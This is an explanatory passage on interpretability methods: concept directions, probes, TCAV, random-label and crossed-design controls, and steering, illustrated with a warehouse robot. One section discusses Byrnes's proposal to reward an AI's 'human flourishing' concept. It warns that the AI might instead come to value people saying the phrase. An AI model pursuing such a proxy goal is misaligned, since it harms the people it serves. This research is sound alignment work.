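Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) prove in *Navigating Neural Space* that logistic regression and support vector machines are also drawn towards such noise-cancelling directions. They also point out that the classifier's direction depends on the units of the activations. If the network stored h₂ at a tenth of its size, the classifier would need ten times the weight on it to cancel the same noise and would point along (1, −8). Its accuracy would stay the same, but its cosine similarity with the true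 difference would drop from 0.78 to 0.12. Rescaling all activations to a common range before training helps, though Pahde and colleagues observe that people often don't do it.

### Pattern-based vectors

The remedy that Pahde and colleagues propose is to turn the prediction around. A classifier predicts the label from all the activations together. They instead predict each activation separately from the label t, and use the slopes as the direction:

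pⱼ = cov(hⱼ, t) / var(t)

They call the result a pattern-based vector and the classifier's weights a filter. In the two-activation example, with t equal to 1 for giving way and 0 otherwise, the slope is 2 for h₁ and 0 for h₂, which recovers the true difference (2, 0). Pahde and colleagues show that for yes-or-no labels the pattern is always the difference between the two class means. The formula also works for concepts that come in degrees, such as how close the robot is to a worker.

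To test the idea, they needed cases where the right direction was known. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of another collection. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each with one defining part, such as a particular beak. For each image, they could measure how the activations changed when only the concept changed. In the image network VGG16, pattern-based directions were closer to these measured changes than support vector machine directions were, at every layer and for all three collections. The support vector machine directions were better for separating images with the concept from images without it.

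This comparison favours pattern-based vectors to some extent, because the average of such before-and-after changes is itself a difference of means. Pahde and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing. A network trained on the altered skin photos had learned to use the timestamp as a shortcut. They retrained it with a penalty for relying on the timestamp direction, then put a timestamp on every test photo. VGG16's accuracy on these photos was 28% before retraining. It rose to 36% with the support vector machine's direction, 37% with logistic regression's and 69% with the pattern-based vector. Its accuracy on clean photos fell only from 82% to 80%.

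The pattern-based vector's advantage varied by network. With EfficientNet-B0, it raised accuracy on the timestamped photos from 55% to 61%, while the classifiers gave no improvement. With ResNet18 on the brightened X-rays, logistic regression reached 74% accuracy, compared with 67% for the pattern-based vector. Pahde and colleagues suspect that other useful information was correlated with the brightness direction.

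Their results come mostly from concepts they inserted themselves, and natural photographs can give the opposite result. In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 39 facial attributes, such as smiling or being bald, from celebrity photos. Each direction's highest cosine similarity with any other attribute's direction averaged 0.82 for differences of means and 0.17 for support vector machines. They then removed each direction from photos that lacked the attribute. This should not have affected a separate classifier that labelled the faces male or female, but its accuracy changed by 15.3 percentage points with differences of means and by 0.02 with support vector machines.

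Many of these attributes occur together. People who wear lipstick often wear other make-up, so the average difference for "lipstick" also includes other make-up. A classifier can give the other make-up less weight if lipstick alone is enough to separate the photos. *ConceptBasis* (2026) describes the same problem in an airplane direction that also captures sky, and addresses it by labelling all the concepts and estimating their effects jointly.

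Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested pairs of photos that were identical except for a watermark, which had made a classifier less accurate. Removing the difference of means left 11% of the lost accuracy unrecovered for one kind of picture and 19% for another, compared with 39% and 69% for the support vector machine's direction. The difference of means therefore seems the better choice for steering when the two sets differ only in the concept, and staging can bring them close to that. The owner could still compute both directions. If they are far apart, something else in her scenes varies with giving way, and she should look for it.

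### Faster, local and curved variants

| Method | What it assumes | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | A flat boundary separates the two sets | Many passes over the examples |
| Difference of means, including FastCAV | The average difference between the sets is the concept | One pass |
| Concept boundary vector | The closest examples of two rival concepts show how the concepts differ | Grows with the square of the number of examples |
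| Concept region | Examples of the concept have similar activations | Grows with the square of the number of examples |

FastCAV computes the direction from the average of all the examples to the average of the concept examples. The average of all the examples lies on the line between the concept and non-concept averages, so this is also the direction of the difference between those two averages. Schmalwasser and colleagues add a large comparison with support vector machines. For ResNet50, FastCAV computed one direction in 1.1 seconds, compared with 135 seconds for a support vector machine, and across models it was 46 times faster on average. The two methods had similar accuracy, and their directions had average cosine similarities between 0.81 and 0.90.

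The classifier was clearly more accurate in the two-activation example, but that calculation assumed that the correlation between the activations was known. Schmalwasser and colleagues had 60 concept images and 60 random ones for layers with hundreds of thousands of activations, far too few to estimate all the correlations. When they tried Fisher's full formula on ResNet50, its accuracy was 72%, compared with 89% for FastCAV. There were exceptions in both directions. In one layer of another network, the support vector machine was 95% accurate and FastCAV only 55%.

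Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, uses only the examples where two rival concepts nearly meet. An algorithm finds pairs of activations, one from each concept, that are close neighbours across the gap. Each pair gives an arrow of length 1:

n = (a₊ − a₋) / ‖a₊ − a₋‖

The concept boundary vector is the direction most similar to all these arrows. Walker tested it on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with each digit as a concept. In almost all cases, moving the activations along the boundary vector raised the network's score for the target digit more than moving them along the ordinary concept activation vector. However, the network had been trained to separate these same concepts. In a larger image network, the algorithm found fewer and fewer pairs in later layers. With 80 staged scenes, the owner's result might depend on a few borderline cases, such as one where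 the operator hesitated.

All of these methods fail if the concept lies between two extremes. Imagine that the owner is interested in "moving at walking pace" and that one activation tracks the robot's speed. In half of the comparison scenes the robot stands still, and in the other half it drives fast. The two averages may then be equal, so the difference of means is zero, and no flat boundary separates the sets. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a solution by Crabbé and van der Schaar, who replace the vector with a concept activation region. Their classifier, a kernel support vector machine, scores a new point by its similarity to the training examples:

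score(h) = Σ aᵢ k(hᵢ, h) + b

Here k measures how similar two sets of activations are, and training sets the weights aᵢ. The boundary can curve around the walking-pace scenes. But steering can no longer add the same vector in every case, because to reach walking pace a stationary robot would have to speed up and a fast one would have to slow down.

A simpler extension is to use several directions at once. *MAxBench* (2026) includes methods that collect many difference vectors and keep the few main directions. *Causal Physics Steering* fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and fitted another. It found that two or three directions captured most of the difference between physically possible and impossible videos.

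Curved boundaries don't always help. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried two nonlinear detectors on one network's activations and got an average AUROC of 0.88 for the face attributes and 0.91 for markings on skin photos, the same as a linear support vector machine. They looked only at the final layer of networks trained on images, so the result might not hold for a robot's policy.

### How much the direction moves when the examples change

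Schmalwasser and colleagues kept their 60 concept images fixed, drew a new set of 60 random images 30 times, and compared the resulting directions. The average cosine similarity between two runs was 0.60 to 0.83 for FastCAV, depending on the network, and 0.22 to 0.45 for the support vector machine. Some of the support vector machine's instability comes from randomness in its training. FastCAV's figures overstate its stability, since every run shared the same concept images and any peculiarities they had. Scherbakov and colleagues ran a stricter test when they compared separate batches of stories, because both sets were new each time.

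Wenkmann and Garreau showed that, with the concept examples fixed, the variance of the direction is inversely proportional to the number of random examples. They proved this for logistic regression, support vector machines, differences of means and concept regions, and found the same in experiments on images, text and tables of data. The difference of means was the most stable for a given amount of computing time. On the face photos used by Zaigrajew and colleagues, it settled at around 300 examples, while classifier directions were still improving at 500.

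A stable direction can still be specific to the examples used to find it. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which directions for the same concept had low cosine similarity when they came from different image collections.

When examples are staged, the concept set is usually the scarcer one, so it makes more sense to treat both sets as samples, as *α-TCAV* (2026) does. If the scenes are independent and vary equally within each set, the variance of the difference of means is proportional to 1/n + 1/N, where n is the number of concept examples and N is the number of comparison examples. With 40 scenes of each kind, this sum is 0.05. If the owner used 4,000 comparison scenes from the robot's ordinary driving instead of 40, the sum would fall only to about 0.025. Staging another 40 scenes of each kind would reduce it by the same amount.

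## What else can separate the examples, and how to rule it out

Staging more scenes will make the owner's direction more stable, but if the worker wears a yellow vest in every scene where the robot gives way, the direction may represent yellow vests instead of the intended concept. Most differences between the two sets of examples have a control, which changes the labels or the scenes so that a probe relying on that difference would do badly.

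### Chance patterns in many dimensions

With enough activations, a linear probe can fit labels that mean nothing. Suppose there are n examples and the layer has d activations. Let yᵢ be 1 if example i shows the concept and −1 if it doesn't. The probe classifies every example correctly if its weights w and constant b satisfy

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ for every example i

That makes n equations with d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on one line, no four on one plane, and so on), the equations have a solution for any set of labels. In two dimensions, for example, a straight line can divide the corners of a triangle in every possible way. It can't do this for the corners of a square, because no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

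So a probe can always separate 200 such examples in a layer with 16,384 activations, even if someone chose the labels by tossing a coin. Even with twice as many examples as unknowns, a flat boundary exists for half of all possible labellings. The owner has 60 training scenes and 1,000 activations, so she would learn nothing from a perfect score on those scenes.

Perfect separation also makes the probe's direction depend on the training algorithm. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that logistic regression without a penalty on large weights then has no best solution, because scaling up the weights always improves the fit. Standard gradient descent moves towards the boundary with the widest gap, but Adam, a popular alternative, gave noticeably different weights.

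Held-out scenes expose accidental patterns, but a small test set leaves room for lucky guesses. The owner tested her probe on ten scenes of each kind. If its scores had nothing to do with the labels, its AUROC would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of

√((10 + 10 + 1) / (12 × 10 × 10)) ≈ 0.13

Anything between about 0.24 and 0.76 would then be unsurprising. Her 0.93 is more than three standard deviations above 0.5, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

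### Random labels

Held-out examples can share more with the training examples than it seems. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. New sentences consist mostly of familiar words, so a probe can identify a word and output its usual part of speech even if the network has not analysed the grammar.

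To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
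| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes have similar accuracy on the real tags, but the network with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify individual words more easily from the first layer.

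*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. A high score on random tags therefore shows that a probe could have solved the real task by memorising, but doesn't show that it did.

In the warehouse, a scene with video frames in both the training and test data is like a familiar word. The owner can pick a random label for each scene, apply it to all of that scene's frames, and retrain the probe. If the probe predicts these random labels well on held-out frames, she should hold out whole scenes instead.

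She can also shuffle the labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether activations copied from one point in a language model's written reasoning would have the intended effect. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often than later ones, so a probe might have learned only the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position. All 50 real probes beat the controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for another, so position alone could not explain their success.

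### Properties that accompany the concept

If the owner films 50 clips of giving way with a slow robot and 50 other clips with a fast one, a speed detector would classify all 100 correctly. Held-out clips from the same batch would not expose it, because they follow the same pattern. A control probe trained on randomly shuffled labels would not expose it either. Shuffling breaks the labels' connection with speed as well as with giving way, so the control probe would score about 50% and the speed detector would look highly selective.

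Shuffling within speed groups would reveal the problem. Every slow clip has the same label, and so does every fast one, so the shuffle changes nothing and the control probe does exactly as well as the real one. No analysis of these clips can tell giving way from slowness. The owner needs different clips:

| | Slow approach | Fast approach |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way | 25 | 25 |
| Not giving way | 25 | 25 |

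In this crossed design, a speed detector correctly classifies the slow clips of giving way and the fast clips of something else, and misclassifies the rest, so it scores 50%. The owner should still check the accuracy in each of the four groups separately, because a probe that relies partly on speed can have a good average. It could score 100% in the two groups where speed gives the right answer and 70% in the other two, for an average of 85%.

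The table uses speed of approach because the owner can vary it independently of whether the robot gives way. If "fast" described the whole clip, there might be no fast clips of giving way, since giving way usually involves slowing down. Slowing down may then be part of the concept rather than a confound. To try to fill the empty group, the owner would have to decide what counts as giving way, for instance whether it includes swinging wide at full speed to leave the worker a clear path.

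Crossing everything quickly becomes impractical. If the owner also wants to vary the workers' vests, the side they come from and the operator, with two options each, there are 32 combinations and only about three clips for each. The difference of means requires less. If each property makes its own separate contribution to the activations, then

d = concept + Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) cⱼ

where pⱼ and qⱼ are the shares of giving-way clips and comparison clips with property j, and cⱼ is that property's contribution. Each property cancels if it is equally common in both sets, even if some combinations never occur. This isn't enough if properties interact. If the network responds strongly to vests in poor light, "vest in poor light" has to be equally common too.

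The owner can only balance the properties she thinks of. For the rest, she can randomize the order of the scenes. Otherwise she might film all the giving-way scenes in the morning, when the battery is full and the workers are fresh. Other kinds of network need different remedies. For chess networks, Chess960 can break up familiar patterns by shuffling the starting positions of the pieces. A language model told to act out a concept presents another problem, because it is also following an instruction in every positive example.

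Once the clips are balanced, the owner can also test her probe on labels it was not trained for. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) did this with probes for properties of text such as a scientific topic or a positive tone. Each probe was almost perfect on its own concept and no better than chance on the others. The owner could check in the same way whether her probe's score predicts vests. She wants an AUROC near 0.5, which is chance level. In her original, unbalanced batch, even a perfect probe for giving way would have failed this test, because it would also have predicted speed perfectly.

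Researchers who collect ordinary photographs instead of staging them have less control. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained substitute probes without any examples of the concept they were supposed to detect. The directions of these probes still had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 to those of the ordinary probes, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two objects often found in the same room.

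### When the network connects two concepts

The link between two concepts may come from the network's own training. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network on each of three sets of generated pictures, which contained several small shapes with different colours and textures. In the first set, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, red and triangles only occurred together. The researchers then compared each network's directions for "red" and "triangle". The two directions had no positive similarity in the first network and a small positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as repeated estimates of a single concept.

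This can lead to wrong conclusions about what a network relies on. One class in these pictures was "striped triangles", regardless of colour. A test that nudges the activations along a concept's direction suggested that the second network relied on red as well as on stripes and triangles. But that network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with a striped triangle, so it was unlikely to be using red. Its direction for red apparently partly represented triangles too.

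Mutually exclusive concepts showed the opposite pattern. Each shape could have only one colour, and the directions for different colours often had negative similarities. The direction for "red" therefore also meant "not blue" and "not green".

If the robot learned to drive in a warehouse where every worker wore a yellow vest, it might have a single representation for "person" and "yellow vest". The owner can test this by staging scenes with workers without vests and trolleys draped in yellow. If no probe can tell these apart, the problem may be the network rather than her examples.

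Some researchers try to separate the directions afterwards. The simplest way is to take the direction for one concept and subtract the part that lies along the other. In photographs of celebrities, for example, beards and neckties often appear together. With both directions scaled to length 1, the corrected direction for beards is

v′ = v_beard − (v_beard · v_necktie) v_necktie

Moving the activations along v′ no longer changes the score for neckties, but the result depends on which of the two directions you correct. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) instead penalises directions that are not at right angles to each other, while keeping each one pointed towards its own concept. The corrected directions were better for adding a single concept to generated pictures. They could also remove a shortcut that a classifier relied on, with less effect on related concepts than ordinary directions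 had.

Subtraction assumes that the directions are at right angles, but the colour directions suggest that networks don't always arrange them that way. It also leaves very little when two directions are nearly the same. If their cosine similarity is 0.95, v′ has a length of √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31, and errors in the original directions can easily dominate it. Staging the missing combinations is a better remedy when an owner can do it.

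### Changing the collection

The pictures in a collection share many things that nobody labelled, such as how people took them and what they considered worth photographing. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. For one network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, they computed directions for 32 concepts from two standard image collections, ADE20k (19,733 labelled pictures) and Pascal (10,103).

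The directions detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. The similarity was only 0.27 even for "ceiling", where AUROC was 0.97 and 0.93, and it was slightly negative for "rock".

Methods that label individual neurons had the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues used each collection to label 123 neurons by the concept each responds to, and 60 of them received very different labels depending on the collection. One neuron was labeled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. The researchers suspect that the labels differ because the collections have different contents. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k pictures.

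Classifier directions also vary between samples from one collection, so such low similarity does not prove that both directions are wrong. Comparing directions from two halves of the same collection would show how much they vary. If their similarity is high and the similarity between collections is low, the choice of collection explains the difference. The owner could make the same comparison with scenes from two warehouses, and test each probe on the other warehouse's scenes.

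Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data. They also found that many concepts are harder to detect than the scenes people use them to explain. On a scale where 100 is perfect, detectors scored 43 for bathrooms but only 19 for showers and 11 for bathtubs. A probe for "bathtub" might therefore do fairly well by detecting bathrooms. Pictures of bathtubs in showrooms and of bathrooms without bathtubs would test this.

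Changing only the comparison set can change what a direction means. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and computed directions for clinical concepts such as "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures". The classifiers for these concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate with random comparison pictures, but 60 to 75% accurate with pictures that experts had marked as lacking the feature.

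But the better classifiers gave odd directions. The one for regular vascular structures had a slightly positive similarity with the one for irregular structures, and zero or negative similarity with everything else, although the two are supposed to be opposites. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this is because both concepts had the same comparison set. If contributions to the activations add up, the reason is easy to see:

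regular − absent = vessels + regular
irregular − absent = vessels + irregular

The directions for regular and irregular structures both contain "vessels". Comparing the two kinds of structure directly would cancel that shared part. The odd pattern disappeared with random comparison pictures, but those classifiers were so inaccurate that the researchers didn't trust either set of directions.

Nicolson and colleagues also varied where the concept appeared in the picture. When they used examples with stripes or colours on only one side, the weights in the resulting direction were concentrated on that side. In the skin photographs, the direction for "dark borders" gave most weight to the top edge. The researchers retrained it with randomly flipped pictures, so that the examples no longer favoured any edge. This improved accuracy, but the direction remained lopsided, so the network itself seemed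 to represent dark borders unevenly. The owner can have workers approach from both sides to test whether a lopsided direction comes from the examples or from the network.

Although each direction belongs to one layer, directions from two layers could have the same effect on the network. Let f be the computation that turns one layer's activations into a later layer's. Two directions v₁ and v₂ have the same effect if

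f(h + v₁) = f(h) + v₂ for every input

Nicolson and colleagues tried to satisfy this for "striped" in a network trained on photographs, but an error remained even when they optimised v₂ for the purpose. They speculate that different layers represent different components of a concept. In one network trained on their generated pictures, probes for shapes were over 93% accurate at every layer. Yet nudging the activations towards "cross" at one layer appeared to make the class "solid red squares" more likely, and doing the same at the next layer appeared to make it less likely. They recommend repeating the analysis at several layers. If the results disagree, the accuracy of the probes won't show which layer's result to trust.

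### Changing the demonstrator

A probe that relies on one operator's way of braking should do worse on another operator's scenes. The owner can also make such habits less useful to the probe by having every operator stage both kinds of scene with the same mix of speeds and vests.

The owner can now hold out all of one operator's scenes instead of a random set. Suppose five operators each stage eight scenes of giving way and eight comparison scenes. She trains the probe on four operators' scenes and tests it on the fifth's, repeating this until each operator has been held out once. She also splits the same 80 scenes at random into 64 for training and 16 for testing. If the average AUROC is 0.93 for random splits and 0.75 for new operators, the probe was relying partly on personal style.

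A low score for a single operator is weaker evidence. With eight scenes of each kind, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of 0.15, so the score of a good probe will also vary a lot. If one operator's score stays low after the researcher films more of their scenes, she should watch them. The operator may give way by steering aside instead of stopping, in which case the examples show two kinds of behaviour under one name.

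She should also calculate AUROC separately for each operator and then average the results. If one operator always drives more cautiously, all of that person's scenes may get higher scores, including the comparison scenes. Pooling the operators could then lower AUROC even if the probe ranked each operator's scenes correctly.

Demonstrators can also be language models. Scherbakov and colleagues used two to generate their stories, so a researcher could train a probe on one model's stories and test it on the other's. A probe that depends on a phrase or type of ending common in the first model's stories would probably do worse on the second's.

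Holding out an operator can't expose habits that all the operators share. Since people exaggerate to make their meaning clear, all five may brake too early for workers. Staged comparison scenes help to some extent, because the operators know they are being filmed in those too, so any general effect of being filmed cancels out. To detect an exaggeration specific to giving way, the owner needs driving that nobody staged.

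### The word in place of the thing

In many kinds of data, a concept's name appears alongside the concept. Yeh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kim and colleagues printed captions on pictures of objects, such as the word "cab" on a picture of a cab. By varying how reliable the captions were, they produced some networks that relied on the caption and others that relied on the object, which they confirmed by testing the networks with only the object or only the text. Fifty online participants then tried to identify which kind of network they were looking at. They were almost always right when they saw results based on concept directions, compared with 52% of the time when they saw maps of the important pixels. If every picture of a cab had carried the word "cab" and no other picture had, nobody could have told from those pictures whether a network relied on the caption or the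 object.

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a proposal that raises the same difficulty with much more at stake. It concerned a future AI that learns somewhat as a human brain does, with a world model that holds its understanding of things and a value function that rates each thought as good or bad. Byrnes suggested finding the concept "human flourishing" in the world model and editing the value function to give that concept a very high value, so that the AI would favour plans it associated with human flourishing.

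To find the concept, developers would show the AI many online videos and record which activations appeared when someone said "human flourishing". In another version, people would label the videos second by second, marking both good examples of human flourishing and uses of the phrase. The developers would then train a predictor on these labels and use it to reward the AI's thoughts.

Byrnes chose a concept that the AI could observe in others because a goal such as "I am being helpful" would require examples of the AI being sincerely helpful. Its developers can't tell those from cases where it acts helpfully for some other purpose.

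Byrnes also warned that the activations might represent someone saying "human flourishing", or someone saying it in an online video, rather than human flourishing itself. An AI that valued those activations might then want more people to say the phrase. He argued that developers should therefore treat the activations only as a candidate for the concept, and check when they occur and what they connect to inside the network before editing anything. The AI would also have to understand that the real world is real and the videos are not, which might require training in a robot body.

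Developers could make the first part of that check more specific with a crossed design. They would collect videos of people thriving while nobody mentions it, videos of a speaker using the phrase in a miserable workplace, and videos with both or neither. Activations that track only the phrase would score 50%. The version with second-by-second labels undermines this design because it counts the phrase as a positive example even when nobody in the video is flourishing.

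If the comparison examples are videos too, "in a video" cancels out of the difference of means. But the direction could still represent flourishing only as it appears on screen, with music and good lighting. Detecting this would require examples from outside videos, which is perhaps the best argument for the robot body.

Byrnes has since become more pessimistic, for a reason that none of these controls addresses. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that a concept like human flourishing is a loose bundle of associations, which will change as the AI learns. In a situation unlike any before, some of the associations may fit and others may not. People can then consult their own sense of what is good, which this AI would lack. One commenter replied that language models such as Claude Opus already reason about fairly unfamiliar moral cases using intuitions from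 their training. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes writes that he still doesn't know how to give such an AI a complicated goal described in words. He thinks developers could reliably install only simpler targets, such as a single concrete concept or something the AI can check immediately.

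## Testing whether the network uses the direction

Even if the owner has balanced her scenes and held out each operator in turn, and her probe still ranks giving way accurately, the robot may brake for people without using the information the probe picks up. To find out, she has to calculate or observe how the robot's actions change when its activations move along the probe's direction.

### Information that later layers ignore

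To see how a layer can carry information that no later layer uses, imagine that the robot's braking score is 3h₁ + 0h₂, where h₁ rises as any obstacle gets closer and h₂ is high only when the robot gives way to a person. A probe can read giving way from h₂, but changing h₂ has no effect on the score. More generally, if the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights W, it ignores every direction v for which Wv = 0, because

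W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

Ordinary training doesn't remove leftover information of this kind as long as it does no harm.

A probe's direction can also mix parts that affect the network's output with parts that don't. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction "dead weight" if a probe relies on it heavily but changing it barely affects the network's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues looked for such parts in a truth probe for the language model Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to judge factual statements wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to break one layer's activations into components. Of the 100 components most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

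They then removed components and counted how often the model's answer switched between "true" and "false". Removing 16 components that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. The probe-only components affected the probe's score much more than the shared ones did.

How well a direction separates the examples is a poor predictor of its effect on the network's behaviour. Across 50 behaviours in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the distance between positive and negative examples explained only 0.2% of the variation in how well steering worked. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models with informative probes, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening along the probe's direction had a selective effect of 33 percentage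 points in Chameleon-7B but no reliable effect in BAGEL. Intervening on 16 directions at once in BAGEL was not selective either, which suggests that the information was entangled with the model's general abilities.

### The slope of an action's score

The owner can first calculate how sensitive the robot's actions are to her direction, without driving it anywhere. Let f be the part of the network that turns the chosen layer's activations h into a score for braking, and let v be the concept direction, scaled to length 1. The directional derivative is the rate at which the score changes as the activations start to move along v:

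S(x) = lim (f(h + εv) − f(h)) / ε as ε → 0
= ∇f(h) · v

The gradient ∇f(h) gives the rate at which the score changes with each activation, so one backward pass through the network is enough to compute S for an input x. If S is 0.4, a step of 0.01 along v raises the braking score by about 0.004.

Kim and colleagues defined this quantity for image classifiers, where f is the score of a class such as "zebra". If a policy scores separate actions, the owner should use the difference between two actions' scores as f, because the actions compete. For example, if the direction raises the score for braking at a rate of 0.4 and the score for driving on at a rate of 0.6, the difference changes at a rate of −0.2. Braking becomes less likely compared with driving on, even though its own score rises. If the policy outputs a speed instead, she can take the derivative of the speed.

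The derivative describes only very small steps. Many networks contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. If the direction acts through a unit that is below its threshold, the derivative through that unit is zero, even though a larger step would switch the unit on.

### The TCAV score

To summarise many inputs, Kim and colleagues count how often the derivative is positive. The method is called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", and its score is

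TCAV = (number of inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs)

For zebras and stripes, the inputs are photographs of zebras. A score near 1 means that a small step towards "striped" almost always raises the zebra score, and a score near 0 means that it almost never does. The owner could use every moment in a normal week when the robot braked. (There is also a Bayesian version for robot policies.)

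The TCAV score can mislead because it counts only the signs of the sensitivities. Suppose the sensitivities at five braking moments are 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.01 and −2.0. Four of the five are positive, so the score is 0.8, which suggests that giving way encourages braking. But the mean is about −0.39, because the first four values are close to zero and the direction strongly discourages braking at the fifth moment. That moment may be the one the owner most needs to examine, so she should plot the sensitivities as well as compute the score.

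The score is also unreliable when sensitivities are close to zero, because a slightly different set of comparison examples can change their sign. Wenkmann and Garreau found that adding random examples made the direction more stable, but after a certain point the score often stopped becoming more stable because some inputs still had sensitivities near zero. They recommend dividing the random examples into several batches, computing a direction and a score from each, and averaging the scores.

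*α-TCAV* objects that smaller batches give noisier directions, which pulls the average towards 0.5. It instead computes one direction from all the examples and replaces each yes-or-no vote with

Φ(S(x) / τ)

Here τ is how much the sensitivity for that input typically varies when someone redraws the examples. Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns 0 into one half and large positive numbers into almost 1. If τ were 0.05 for all five braking moments, the new score would be 0.51 instead of 0.8. That is a fairer summary of four negligible effects and one negative one, but it still doesn't show how large the negative one is. The owner has only 40 staged scenes of giving way, which is too few to split into batches, so a single direction probably suits her better.

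### Comparing the score with chance

Even a meaningless direction can have a TCAV score of 1. Suppose the chosen layer is the last one before the output, and the braking score is a weighted sum of its activations. The gradient is then the same for every input, and so is S. Every direction, including a random one, therefore has a score of either 0 or 1.

Over many random directions, though, the scores average out to 0.5. Every direction is as likely as its opposite, and reversing a direction turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2. Kim and colleagues base their significance test on this. They compute a TCAV score for each of their 500 or so training runs, and a two-sided t-test checks whether the average score differs from 0.5:

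t = (average score − 0.5) / (s / √500)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. They use two, so a threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025. In one layer of an image network, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and the test rightly rejected it.

For comparison, the owner can also split scenes from ordinary driving into two groups at random, fit a direction between them, compute its score, and repeat this many times. If half of these directions score 1, a score of 1 for giving way does not distinguish that direction from random ones. Nicolson and colleagues similarly describe the test as a comparison with random vectors.

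With 500 runs, even very small effects become statistically significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 gives a t of about 3.4, well beyond either threshold, but few people would call that concept important. A correction for two tests is too weak for a broad search. Testing 20 concepts in each of 10 layers takes 200 tests, which could produce about five false positives at a threshold of 0.025.

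### Early evidence from captions and eye scans

Researchers can rarely check a TCAV score, because they don't know what the network relies on. Kim and colleagues made a check possible with captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks on these pictures, replacing a different share of the captions with random words for each network. At a noise level of 30%, for example, a picture of a cab had a 30% chance of carrying a random word such as "rabbit".

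Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much each network relied on the object. Kim and colleagues also computed a direction for the object and one for the caption, using captions on a background of shuffled pixels for the caption direction. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption, and the TCAV scores showed the same pattern. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the object.

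In that experiment, 50 participants used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification, to judge whether the object or the caption mattered more. They did little better than guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. According to the survey by Yeh and colleagues, people who saw concept-based results answered almost perfectly, but the original paper reports testing people only on saliency maps. The experiment is therefore evidence that those maps were hard to interpret, but not that people interpret TCAV scores well.

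In the medical case, the network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors use to diagnose that grade and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the score was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell it to give these aneurysms less weight.

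This was a useful lead, but it doesn't explain the mistake. A high score for grade 1 means the sign tends to raise the network's grade-1 score, which on its own would make the mistake less likely. The researchers would have needed to show that the sign raised the grade-2 score by more.

These results were good early evidence that the method can work, but a printed word and a cucumber are easy to tell apart. Nicolson et al. and Ramaswamy et al. found that in harder cases, entangled concepts, the choice of layer and the choice of picture collection can all distort the result. A TCAV score is now better treated as a quick way to find candidates for a direct test.

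### Adding and removing a direction

The direct test is steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

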